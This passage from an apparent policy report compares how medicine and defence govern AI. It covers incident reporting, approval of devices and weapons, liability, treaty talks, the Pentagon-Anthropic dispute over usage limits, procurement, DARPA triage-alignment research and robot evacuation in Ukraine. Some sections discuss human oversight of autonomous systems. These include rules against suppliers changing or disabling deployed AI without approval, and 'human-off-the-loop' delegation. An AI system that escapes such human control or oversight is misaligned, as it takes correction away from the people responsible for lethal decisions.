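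A scheme for military AI would therefore need a clear list of what to report. The list could include a protected site on a target list, a friendly aircraft that software has classified as a missile, or a drone that keeps searching after it should have stopped. Computers could log some of these events automatically, so that recording them would not depend on someone having the courage to report them.

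Secrecy is an obstacle to incident reporting, but armed forces have partly overcome it in aviation. After a serious accident, the US Air Force can run a safety investigation in which it promises witnesses confidentiality, and a separate investigation for legal and public purposes. An office outside the chain of command, with security-cleared staff, could handle reports about AI in the same way. Removing names would often not be enough to protect people's identities, because everyone in a small unit knows who was on duty. The office could describe the software fault to other units without giving the place, date or mission.

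Legal exposure is a harder problem. An analyst who admits helping to choose a target like the school in Minab might be confessing to a role in a war crime, and no reporting office should be able to promise immunity for that. States have a duty to investigate such crimes, and the victims' families have a strong claim to know who was responsible. Blame-free reporting should therefore cover near misses, as it does in aviation, and leave deaths to a formal investigation. An analyst could then safely report that she had almost approved a school as a target, early enough for the warning to prevent an attack.

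People also need to believe that a report will make a difference. In November 2026, an army major complained to Congress that senior officers had ignored warnings about weak defences at a command post in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers on 1 March. The Army's unpublished report defends the preparations, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism*, and the case has no known connection with AI. If the major is right, the warnings had no effect, like the remarks about Minab. Anyone who reports a fault through a confidential scheme should therefore be told what has changed as a result, and be able to take the matter to an independent body if nothing has.

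## Law, responsibility and procurement

When an autonomous system harms someone, the law has to determine who is responsible among the people who built it, approved it, bought it and acted on its output. In medicine, an outside body usually approves the system, and an injured patient can go to court. In defence, the organisation that wants a weapon generally approves it too, and people injured by mistake often have no court that will hear their case.

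### Who approves a medical system

A manufacturer that wants to sell an AI device in the United States has to state its intended use, including what it does, which patients it is for and who will use it. Most AI devices then take the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. New kinds of device, such as IDx-DR in 2018, go through a fuller review. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, the most demanding route.

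Some decision-support software needs no review because, since 2016, US law has not treated it as a device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, and clinicians must be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance so that some software offering only one recommendation can also avoid review. Software can also come into wide use without clearance, as Epic's sepsis model did in hundreds of hospitals.

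In the European Union, private organisations called notified bodies assess most diagnostic software before it goes on sale. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most of this software. Manufacturers must control the quality of their training data, keep logs and design the system for human oversight that takes account of automation bias. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, these duties were due to start in August 2027, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028. For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as the triage of emergency patients, they start on 2 December 2027. The older device rules apply in the meantime.

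The AI Act excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. It therefore covers a triage program sold to both hospitals and an army, but not a program that only selects targets, even though the targeting program's errors could kill more people.

Britain still regulates medical devices under rules from 2002, which let manufacturers classify some software as low-risk and certify it themselves. The MHRA plans to require outside assessment for more of this software, and in September 2025 the government set up a national commission to advise on rules for AI in healthcare.

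### Who approves a weapon

A 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law. Britain has joined the treaty. The United States has not, but it reviews weapons under its own policy. In both countries the defence ministry's lawyers carry out the review, and no outside regulator can reject their conclusion.

American policy on autonomous weapons comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and last reissued in January 2023. The directive does not ban these weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that it requires "appropriate" human judgement over the use of force, which need not mean manual control. People have to decide how, when, where and why a weapon will be used, but they may decide before it is switched on. The weapon must finish its attack within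 the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask the operator for further instructions.

For weapons within its scope, the directive adds a senior review to the ordinary legal and technical ones. Three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve the weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before forces receive it. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for urgent military need. A recent law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any waiver.

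The review exempts human-supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks. A Patriot battery protecting a base would probably qualify, even though Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Such weapons have been in service for decades, which makes the exemption understandable, but long service did not make the Nimrod XV230 aircraft safe.

The directive also applies only to weapon systems, so software that recommends targets to an officer may fall outside it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. Lawyers dispute the boundary even for the weapons themselves. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

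Medicine and defence have therefore made the same exception for advisory software, regulating it more lightly because they expect a person to check its advice. The experiments on radiologists and doctors show how often people fail to do so. The medical exception at least applies only if the clinician can see why the software made its recommendation. The Pentagon could adopt a similar condition and exempt targeting software from senior review only if an officer can examine the underlying images and intelligence in the time she will actually have. A process that allows 20 seconds per target would not meet that condition.

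### American and British policy in 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and required annual reviews after that. The memorandum is meant to speed up AI adoption by removing "unnecessary barriers", but it also requires systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It replaces the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on the same subject.

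The deadline passed on 3 September. No new version of the directive appears to have been made public by late November, so outsiders cannot tell what the Pentagon has changed, if anything. The law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees of a change within 30 days, but it does not require a public announcement.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum to question whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. He also argued in the letter, which DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes, that if an American weapon killed allied troops or local civilians, the host country might close its bases to US forces. An enemy would then have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing them. This is speculative, but a jammer or a false target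 costs far less than an attack on the base.

The unpublished targeting doctrine of April 2026 foresees AI initiating actions while people monitor it. According to NDTV, it also says that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but does not provide them.

A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This response and the doctrine can both be true, because the official described present practice and the doctrine describes a possible future. But the assurance is weaker than it sounds, because nobody defined a "critical" decision and Directive 3000.09 does not require a human in the loop. The Pentagon could therefore change the practice without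 breaking its own rule.

Some rules have little formal force. In 2021 the Pentagon set out six tenets for responsible AI, including oversight, verification and monitoring in use. Alissa Czyz, who directed a Government Accountability Office review, pointed out that the tenets are only a memo, not a department instruction. The office surveyed officials from ten of the more than 300 AI projects under way. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are, and some were at an early stage.

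The council that was supposed to coordinate this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter defining its responsibilities. Oliverio quotes Representative Don Bacon's complaint that the department has plenty of people in charge but often "too little clarity in who is responsible for what".

Britain's Ministry of Defence uses a different phrase, requiring "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon as it acts or setting its limits beforehand. JSP 936, the ministry's directive on dependable AI, names the senior officers who must ensure this involvement. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional development, lists three such wordings among Australia's coalition partners, all based on the same law. In a joint operation, one ally's software might therefore recommend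 a target to an officer whose country expects a different kind of check.

### One wrong decision in each sector

Suppose a hospital's software gives a low score to a mammogram that contains a cancer, and the radiologist agrees with it. Or suppose that, in a war, software meant to recognise protected sites fails to flag a clinic, and an officer takes the missing flag to mean that the building is a lawful target.

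| | The missed cancer | The bombed clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the system | A regulator or notified body | Defence officials and military lawyers |
| Who put it to use | The hospital | The commander |
| Who acted on its output | The radiologist | The officer who authorised the attack |
| Who investigates | The hospital, the regulator and perhaps a court | Usually the armed forces that carried out the attack |
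| Who may have to pay | The doctor, hospital or manufacturer, often through insurance | The state, often only if it chooses to |

The patient would probably first sue the radiologist or the hospital that employs her. To win, the patient generally has to show that the radiologist fell below the standard of a reasonable colleague. But the software may also have lowered that standard. In the NHS study by Taib and colleagues, the typical reader using the tool overlooked most of the cancers it missed. An expert witness could therefore truthfully say that most radiologists with the same software would have missed the cancer too.

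The legal risk may also encourage doctors to follow the AI. In a 2025 experiment led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University, 73% of mock jurors held a radiologist liable for missing a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, compared with 50% when the AI had also missed it. A doctor who knows this has a reason to accept doubtful alarms and less reason to look closely at scans the AI has cleared.

If the patient sues the manufacturer, it can argue that its instructions tell radiologists to make their own judgement, and that one missed cancer does not prove a defect because the regulator knew the software would miss some. The US Supreme Court held in 2008 that premarket approval blocks most state-law claims about a device's design. Claims about 510(k) devices, which include most medical AI, generally survive. The hospital may still bear much of the cost, because software suppliers often insist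 on contract terms that shift it to the customer.

If each of these people behaved reasonably, the patient may receive nothing. A new EU directive on product liability will make this less likely. It covers products sold after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. If technical complexity makes it too difficult for the patient to prove that a product was defective, a court may presume that it was, but the patient must still show that a defect was likely. The European Commission has withdrawn a separate proposal on liability for AI.

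A simpler solution is for the manufacturer to accept liability in advance. The American Medical Association has held since 2019 that developers of autonomous medical AI should accept liability for its errors and insure against them, and the company behind IDx-DR says it does. This works well when the software decides alone, but it is much harder to apply when both the software and a doctor misread a mammogram.

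It is harder to hold anyone responsible for the attack on the clinic. The officer who authorised it has usually committed no war crime if he honestly and reasonably believed that the building was a military target. His commander can be criminally responsible for subordinates' crimes if he knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. But a program cannot commit a crime, so this rule applies only if a human subordinate did.

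After the 2015 attack on the hospital in Kunduz, the US military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, because its investigators concluded that nobody had meant to hit a hospital. United Nations investigators were stricter about the school strike in Minab, treating the failure to verify the target as grounds for finding a war crime. If courts accepted that reasoning, an officer could not escape responsibility by leaving verification to software.

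Contractors have strong protection from liability in the United States. They are generally not liable for a design the government approved in reasonable detail, as long as the equipment matched it and they disclosed the dangers they knew about. After the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, relatives of some victims sued the US government and companies that had supplied the ship's Aegis system. A US appeals court rejected the claims in 1992 because they arose from combat. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims as part of a settlement with Iran, without admitting liability.

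British soldiers have had more success suing their own ministry. In 2003 a British tank in Iraq fired on another, killing two of its crew. Families argued that the Ministry of Defence should have provided better identification equipment and training. The Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that the claims could go to trial, because decisions about equipment made far from the battlefield do not automatically have the same legal protection as decisions in combat. The ruling matters for AI because officials usually accept a classifier's error rate in an office, years before the system is used in combat, but it does little to help foreign civilians.

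The American doctrine makes commanders responsible for the effects of an attack whatever tools they use, and NSPM-11 also holds them accountable. This is fair only if the commander could have known better. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when a system they barely controlled fails. A commander who never learned how often the software fails to recognise clinics could be in that position, and so could a radiologist with too many scans to read.

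One remedy is to record who accepted each risk. The official who approved the aid would sign for its measured miss rate, the commander for using it in a particular city, and the officer for the evidence he checked. Investigators could then see where someone had ignored a warning. Without such records, a panel at the 2021 conference could give only a general answer when the audience asked what would happen if an AI system failed to distinguish civilians from fighters, which was that understanding the "black box" is partly a way to find out who is responsible.

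Workplace safety law offers a model for using such records. Rhodri Morgan of the Health and Safety Executive told the same conference that its investigators ask whether an organisation followed good practice, and that failing to do so breaks the law. They do not need to prove that anyone intended harm. Armed forces could make it a disciplinary offence to field a system without its required tests, even if the system has killed no one. This would cover some conduct that is worse than an innocent mistake but falls short of a war crime.

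### The case for a treaty

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In early September 2026, American and Russian diplomats removed several safeguards from a draft agreement, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*. The draft no longer required weapons to be "predictable" and "reliable" or people to check certain targets that AI had identified, and it no longer contained a clause on ethical considerations. The Post's account relies on three people familiar with the talks and the documents.

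The deletion is odd because only three months earlier NSPM-11 had required American systems to be reliable. The United States probably objected less to the standard than to other countries having a say in whether the country had met it.

On 21 November the convention's review conference in Geneva agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons. Government experts will also recommend whether it should be legally binding, so the path to a treaty is "still open", the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said in News. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 of the convention's 128 members wanted a binding treaty, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed one. The convention works by consensus, so any one of these three countries can block a treaty.

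Opponents of a new treaty argue that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Whatever weapon they use, attackers must distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take precautions. The US government has argued since 2018 that automated targeting could make attacks more accurate and spare civilians. A ban drafted too early might then prohibit weapons that would have saved lives. Compliance would also be hard to verify, because a software update can make a supervised drone autonomous without changing anything an inspector could see.

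The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest. It points out that in October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported negotiations. Supporters can argue that general duties specify what result a commander must avoid, but not how much testing is enough or how long an officer needs to check a target. National policies can specify these details, but they are easier to change than treaties, since a president can order a new policy in 90 days.

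The supporters can cite medicine's history on one point. American patients could already sue over dangerous devices when a contraceptive device called the Dalkon Shield injured thousands of women. The threat of lawsuits had not kept it off the market, and in 1976 Congress gave the FDA the power to require evidence of safety before sale. The laws of war are likewise enforced mostly after an attack. The case for prior rules is even stronger in war, because victims seldom receive damages.

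The main weakness of a treaty on autonomous weapons would be enforcement. The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines led its members to destroy tens of millions of them, though the United States, Russia and China never joined. But in 2025, five European members that border Russia decided to leave because they feared an attack. An autonomous weapons treaty would probably restrain many countries in peacetime, but they would be most likely to leave it when they feared a war, which is also when its limits would matter most.

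A binding rule on testing and records might last longer than a ban on a whole class of weapons, because even a country under threat needs its weapons to work. The rule would be a modest achievement, since it would not satisfy people who think no machine should decide to kill, and a country could still hide its test results.

### What a supplier may forbid

A medical manufacturer limits its product by stating an intended use, but an American doctor may use a legally marketed device for a purpose the FDA never reviewed if she judges that it will help her patient. The manufacturer generally may not promote that use. If a clinic screened children with software that the FDA had authorised only for adults, the manufacturer could fairly say it had never claimed the software worked on children, and the clinic would have to justify its decision. The EU is stricter. Once its high-risk duties apply,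 hospitals will have to follow the instructions for use, and an organisation that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose can take on the manufacturer's legal duties.

In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic publicly disputed who sets the limits on military use of a supplier's AI. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* explains that the Pentagon decided in January to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, whose models ran on the Pentagon's classified networks, refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use but would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage.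 Anthropic sued, and courts in California and Washington reached different preliminary decisions in the spring.

Anthropic gave two reasons for its limit on weapons. The first is that its technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. This resembles a manufacturer's statement of intended use, and tests could prove it wrong. The second, that a person should make the final decision to use force, is a moral claim that no test would settle. The restriction on surveillance is also mainly a moral and political judgement.

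The Pentagon has a good argument against letting suppliers set moral limits on how it uses their software. Voters can remove a government but not a company's executives, and a supplier that could withdraw its software during a battle would have power over soldiers' lives without being accountable to them. The company can reply that refusing to sell a product for a particular purpose is different from commanding an army, and that the Pentagon could have bought from someone else. But the Pentagon should want to hear from the supplier about reliability, because the supplier may know more than any buyer about how the model fails.

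Neither restriction would have stopped the use that has probably mattered most so far. The Washington Post reported that the US military used Anthropic's AI to help find and destroy nearly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. A limit on fully autonomous weapons does not cover software that recommends targets to people, even if those people have very little time to consider them.

NSPM-11 has since strengthened the buyer's position. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable a system that forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, unless they grant a waiver of up to a year. Crowell & Moring expects these policies to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims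 to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). The privacy group EPIC says the memorandum pays only "lip service" to civil liberties (*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI*, 2026).

The rule against unapproved changes makes sense for a weapon, since a crew should not discover in combat that the software behaves differently. But the rule also prevents a supplier from changing the software on its own when it finds a dangerous fault. In medicine, the manufacturer can recall a device on its own initiative, and regulators expect it to. A defence contract should require the supplier to report such a fault immediately to someone who can suspend the system, and should protect the supplier from losing the contract for reporting it. The armed forces would still decide whether to stop using the system, but they could not later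 claim that they were unaware of the fault.

### Buying technology that keeps changing

Buyers often have to commit to a product before they know what it will become. The 2021 conference held a panel on this problem, with two speakers from medicine and one from defence. Michael Boniface, who directs an IT research centre at Southampton, said that medicines and ordinary devices had a well-established path to approval and then to clinical endorsement, but digital tools and AI did not. He was working on a system to predict when chronic lung disease would flare up, and he wanted the officials who buy NHS services to know how such tools change care.

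Trevor Taylor described a different difficulty in defence, where he said the private sector consumed about 60% of the budget. The ministry, the arms industry and other companies have to agree where their responsibilities begin and end, including who owns the data, who prepares it and who protects the system. Ownership matters because a ministry that does not own the test data or the logs cannot investigate an accident without the supplier's cooperation. Naiseh and colleagues record no contract terms that would settle these questions.

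The law panel at the same conference warned that a technology developed for one purpose can be used for another, so regulators need to control how people use it as well as how companies develop it. The panel preferred shared principles to detailed rules. The Pentagon's experience with its six tenets weakens the case for relying on principles, since some project teams did not build the tenets into their requirements.

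A contract can make a principle enforceable. Hospitals and armed forces could both insist on notice of every new version, the right to test it before use, access to logs after an accident and the right to keep the old version while they investigate. Large buyers can obtain such terms much more easily than a single hospital, so NHS trusts would do well to negotiate together. The contract could also include the change control plans that device regulators accept, and make payment depend on the supplier keeping to them.

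Under Project Agincourt, which Hegseth set up in September 2026, the Pentagon will choose which autonomous systems to buy in quantity based on how they perform in competitions, exercises and combat, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. The project brings companies together with the units that will use their products and is meant to lead to a new military command by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the small office in charge will also prototype a buying process built around rapid testing and fielding.

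Users will probably notice a useless drone sooner than a distant procurement office would, and a contract that ends when a product fails is better than one that runs for 20 years regardless. But combat performance is a risky measure of quality, because a unit can easily count the vehicles its drones destroyed, while identifying the civilians they killed may take months, if anyone investigates. A company paid according to the number of vehicles destroyed has little reason to reduce civilian deaths. The contract should therefore require an independent count of mistaken attacks before the Pentagon places a larger order, and should classify a strike as unresolved until someone has established what it hit.

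## Military medicine: autonomous triage, evacuation and treatment

An army medic owes her patients the same care a hospital doctor does, but an enemy may be jamming her radio and her commander may want some of the wounded back in the fight. A machine that helps her has to meet hospital standards under those conditions.

### Why trained experts disagree about triage

Triage means sorting injured people by how urgently they need treatment and how likely it is to help, when there are too many to treat at once. American military medics use four categories. "Immediate" casualties will soon die without treatment that could save them, "delayed" ones can wait, and "minimal" ones have minor wounds. "Expectant" casualties will probably die even with treatment, or would need time and supplies that could save several others.

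Medics may disagree about the facts, such as whether a pale, quiet soldier is bleeding internally, or about whom to treat first even when they agree on the facts. For example, one medic might pass over a man with a 10% chance of survival because she could save two others in the same time, while another might treat him first because he is the worst off.

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu et al., 2024) identifies six attributes that affect triage decisions, based on earlier research and interviews with triage experts.

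| Attribute | What someone with a high score tends to do |
|---|---|
| Protocol focus | Follow the written rules even in an unusual case |
| Fairness | Apply the same criteria to every patient |
| Risk aversion | Prefer the more certain option to a gamble that might save more |
| Continuing care | Finish with the current patient before starting on the next |
| Moral desert | Favour people who are not to blame for what happened |
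| Utilitarianism | Do the most good for the most people |

In war, the First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which the wounded are treated, including wounded enemies. A medic who treated enemies last because she thought they deserved it would be breaking the law.

### In the Moment

Developers usually test AI by comparing its answers with correct ones. DARPA (2022) announced a programme called In the Moment for decisions on which experts disagree, starting with triage. The idea came partly from medical imaging, where experts who outline the same organ on a scan draw slightly different lines, and a program does well if its line falls within the range of theirs.

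According to DARPA (2023), the companies Kitware and Parallax would build the algorithms, and CACI would run the evaluation. Ethical and legal experts would advise throughout.

The researchers first measure a person's attributes by asking what she would do in a series of scenarios. In a simplified example, a medic who stays with her current patient in 14 of 20 scenarios scores 0.7 for continuing care. An algorithm that stays in 14 gets the same score.

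This match could mean very little. With only 20 scenarios, the medic's underlying rate could be anywhere from about 0.48 to 0.85. She and the algorithm could also have chosen differently in as many as 12 of them. A useful alignment score therefore has to compare individual choices as well as averages.

The next step is to make an algorithm choose as the person would. Hu and colleagues wrote 62 scenarios and, without retraining the language model, described the desired attribute in its instructions. They asked the model several times to show the attribute and several times to show its opposite. They counted the first set of answers as votes for the chosen options and the second set as votes against them, which improved the results.

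*ALIGN* (2025) includes a scenario in which a thief has the most serious injuries. A model without special instructions treats the thief first because of those injuries, but an instruction to favour moral desert would be a reason to treat someone else first.

Instructions are easy to change, but their wording needs careful review. *DecisionFlow* (2025), which tests another method with the same attributes, refers to "the unique demands and ethical considerations" of military medicine in its description of low fairness. This wording makes unequal treatment sound like professional judgement.

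Extreme attributes are also easier to describe than moderate ones. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025), which DARPA funded through the same programme, tried to match the choices of three imaginary people with low, medium and high risk tolerance. Language models and an older method based on past cases did about equally well, but the older method was slightly better for the person with medium tolerance. Most real experts are probably closer to the middle than to either extreme.

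The last step is to test whether people would let the algorithm decide. DARPA planned to show triage professionals decisions made by humans, aligned algorithms and unaligned algorithms, without revealing the source of each, and ask which decision-maker they would delegate to.

The reported results are favourable. Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* reports that the company's algorithms matched human decision-makers on several attributes in the first phase and earned higher trust ratings than unaligned models. McVay's CACI presentation, *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, reports that alignment predicts trust and that alignment on several attributes at once predicts delegation.

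Kitware is describing its own product, and the finding is mostly unsurprising, since people tend to approve of decisions they would have made themselves. It also does not show whether the delegation was wise. A medic who often overlooks internal bleeding might delegate to a machine that overlooks it too. Researchers would have to include cases with a known medical answer, and count how often each decision-maker got it wrong, to find out whether the machine deserves the medic's trust.

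The second phase, which began in April 2025, extends the work to cybersecurity and to "human-off-the-loop" delegation, in which the machine decides without supervision. This makes the difference between trust and trustworthiness more important.

### The DARPA Triage Challenge

The DARPA Triage Challenge, a three-year competition that ended in November 2026, tried to give medics information they lack, whereas In the Moment concentrates on values. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) describes two stages of triage. In the first, drones and ground robots find casualties and identify those a medic should examine immediately, particularly people with heavy bleeding or airway injuries. In the second, sensors on the casualties' bodies help predict who will need life-saving treatment.

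DARPA's *Systems Competition* lists four preliminary tests for robots. Actors and manikins played the casualties at a training site in Texas. The robots had 15 minutes to find casualties and five minutes to identify the severely injured, and they lost points for false alarms. They also had to report injuries, alertness and evacuation priority. In an optional test, they measured heart and breathing rates from a distance.

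The best teams then worked with medics. Half the score depended on how quickly and accurately the machines located and classified casualties, 30% on evacuation decisions, and 20% on treating severe cases before they "died". Teams earned 15 extra points if their machines ran autonomously at least 60% of the time.

RoboScout, from the University of Maryland, won the $1.5 million grand prize, and DART, led by the research organisation Battelle, won $500,000 as runner-up. DARPA lists DART as the winner of three of the four preliminary tests, and its *Three Years, Three Events* shows that DART beat RoboScout in both earlier years. The team with the best components was therefore not the best at working with medics, which is a good reason to test medics and the technology together.

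RoboScout's drones searched open ground while three robot dogs looked inside buildings and under vehicles. Herschbach (2026), in *UMD's Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage*, lists colour and thermal cameras, radar and microphones among their sensors. The dogs estimated a casualty's heart rate from tiny colour changes in the face, and breathing from chest movement. Coloured pins on the medics' tablets showed where each casualty was and how urgent the case seemed.

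Two medics working with robots found every casualty, while medics without robots found about half, according to UA.News' *Zespół z Maryland wygrał 1,5 mln dolarów w konkursie DARPA* (2026), which summarises a report by Ars Technica. The system also identified three people who seemed stable at first but were getting worse from simulated internal bleeding. The difference in casualties found is impressive, but it comes from a few staged scenarios.

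Humans controlled RoboScout's machines for almost 40% of each run, just within the limit for the autonomy bonus, probably on purpose. The bonus gives a team a reason to leave a robot alone even when a person could steer it better, although autonomy itself does not help the casualties.

Jeremy Pamplin, who manages the programme, said that the teams' models still need checking on data from real trauma patients. A rehearsal that summer showed how a distant sensor might miss a wound. *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous* (Tucker, 2026) describes a medic cutting away the clothes of a manikin with a severed arm. He was preparing a tourniquet when blood spurted from a second wound, in the manikin's thigh.

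Joshua Gaus, an engineer on the team, says in the University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage* that robots will miss anything absent from their training data. In 2020, Ewa Nowara and colleagues found that the colour method was less accurate on the darkest skin. Mud and camouflage paint would probably interfere too, so an army should test the method on dirty faces of every skin tone.

DARPA's *Data Competition* describes a separate contest in which teams trained software on more than 6,000 real trauma cases. In the final, they had to predict life-saving treatments from the first five minutes of care and adjust their recommendations when resources were scarce. In 2025, the leading team scored 25.87 with detailed records and 25.53 with vital signs alone, while the second team's score fell further, from 26.40 to 24.40. The leading team's small drop is encouraging for battlefield use, where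 a medic may have a pulse reading but no medical history.

The US Army has begun its own field trials. EIN Presswire's *The 68th Theater Medical Command hosts autonomous triage and treatment challenge* (2026) reports that soldiers in Poland tried sensors with predictive AI in May 2026. The organisers wanted to know whether the devices gave useful information or interfered with care.

### Evacuation by robot in Ukraine

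Ukraine already uses ground robots to evacuate its wounded. Massed drones have made the journey very dangerous for crewed vehicles. *CASEVAC on the frontline* (Thomas, 2026) discusses this problem in connection with MAUL, a Ukrainian evacuation robot. Ukrainian ground robots carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*, but this total includes supply and combat missions.

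These machines have little autonomy because people usually drive them by remote control. Dagens' *Ukrainian troops risk their lives to recover disabled battlefield robots* describes a mission near Pokrovsk in which operators took about seven hours to deliver equipment and bring back two wounded soldiers. They had to steer through mud and possible minefields while watching for Russian drones.

A casualty may not survive such a journey without treatment first. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Blood by drone, then a monowheel and a robot* that one soldier needed more than a litre of blood at his position before a robot could carry him 14 kilometres to safer ground.

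Russian forces also attack the robots with drones and artillery during evacuation missions, as *Four ground robots for one evacuation* describes (Murdoch, 2026). *Ukraine's ground robots just got much bigger* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that a newer, car-sized robot can carry three casualties at once. This means fewer trips, but one hit could kill all three, whereas a unit that loses one of several small robots can send another.

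The law gives robots only limited protection. A vehicle counts as medical transport only while it is doing exclusively medical work, so the enemy may lawfully attack a robot that is taking ammunition to the front. The same robot may look no different from the air when it is bringing a wounded soldier back.

Accounts of individual rescues show that robots can evacuate casualties but not how often they succeed, because armed forces have little reason to publicise failures. A fair evaluation would count every casualty a robot was sent to evacuate, including those who died before it arrived or during the journey. It would also count soldiers hurt while retrieving broken robots, since troops sometimes enter dangerous ground to do this.

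The US Army is at an earlier stage. It tested vehicles from six companies in Hawaii in November 2026, partly because carrying one wounded soldier can require four others. MeriTalk's *Army Plans Up to 6 Autonomous Resupply Agreements* reports that evaluators found some vehicles lacked mobility or carried their weight too high to be stable.

### Automatic fluids and ventilation

A casualty may spend hours on an uncrewed vehicle with nobody beside him. Closed-loop treatment could help by measuring his condition and adjusting fluids or breathing support automatically, much as an insulin pump adjusts its dose. A simple controller for blood pressure sets the flow of fluid in proportion to how far the pressure is below its target:

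*flow* = *K* × (*target pressure* − *measured pressure*)

Suppose the target is 65 mmHg, the measured pressure is 50, and *K* is 10 millilitres per minute for each mmHg. The controller gives 150 millilitres a minute, so a litre lasts less than seven minutes. If the patient is still bleeding, his pressure may stay low and the controller will use up the supply. If a sensor slips and gives a false low reading, the controller will overload a patient who needs no fluid. The controller therefore needs a cap on the total volume and a way to check the sensor.

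Researchers have tested automatic fluid treatment for blood loss mainly on laboratory rigs and in animals. George Kramer's group in Texas tested it on sheep in the 2000s. In 2022, Eric Snider and colleagues at the US Army Institute of Surgical Research compared controllers on a rig that imitates a patient's circulation.

Operating theatres provide better evidence. In a 2021 trial of 38 surgical patients by Alexandre Joosten and colleagues, a computer adjusted a drug that raises blood pressure and advised on fluids for one group. Those patients had low blood pressure for 1.2% of the operation, compared with 21.5% for patients whose doctors made the adjustments by hand. But an anaesthetist was present throughout, and the trial did not test the system on soldiers bleeding from untreated wounds.

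Automatic ventilation is more developed, since some hospital ventilators already adjust themselves to a patient's oxygen and carbon dioxide levels. In 2009, Jay Johannigman and colleagues tested automatic oxygen control on injured patients in hospital and found that it used less oxygen. Using less oxygen would be valuable where soldiers have to carry every cylinder.

Autonomous trauma surgery is still a goal. DARPA's *Surgical Competition* offers $3.5 million in prizes for robots that can assist surgeons and, eventually, perform complex operations alone.

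### Ten casualties and two places

Suppose a medic has ten casualties, an evacuation robot arrives with room for two, and the next vehicle is six hours away. Jamming has cut the radio link to the surgeon and commander who would normally choose whom to evacuate. The robot's software has assessed all ten casualties and classified five as safe to wait. The table gives invented estimates for the other five.

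| Casualty | Survives if evacuated now | Survives if left for six hours | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier with internal bleeding | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Captured enemy with a chest wound | 75% | 25% | 50 points |
| Quiet soldier with no visible wound | 90% | 55% | 35 points |
| Soldier with a severe head wound | 15% | 5% | 10 points |
| Drone pilot with a broken arm | 99% | 95% | 4 points |

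A medic who evacuates the people least likely to survive the wait would take the person with the head wound and the soldier with internal bleeding. On average, this saves 0.7 more lives than evacuating no one. If she instead takes those who gain most from evacuation, she chooses the soldier with internal bleeding and the prisoner, and saves 1.1 more lives on average.

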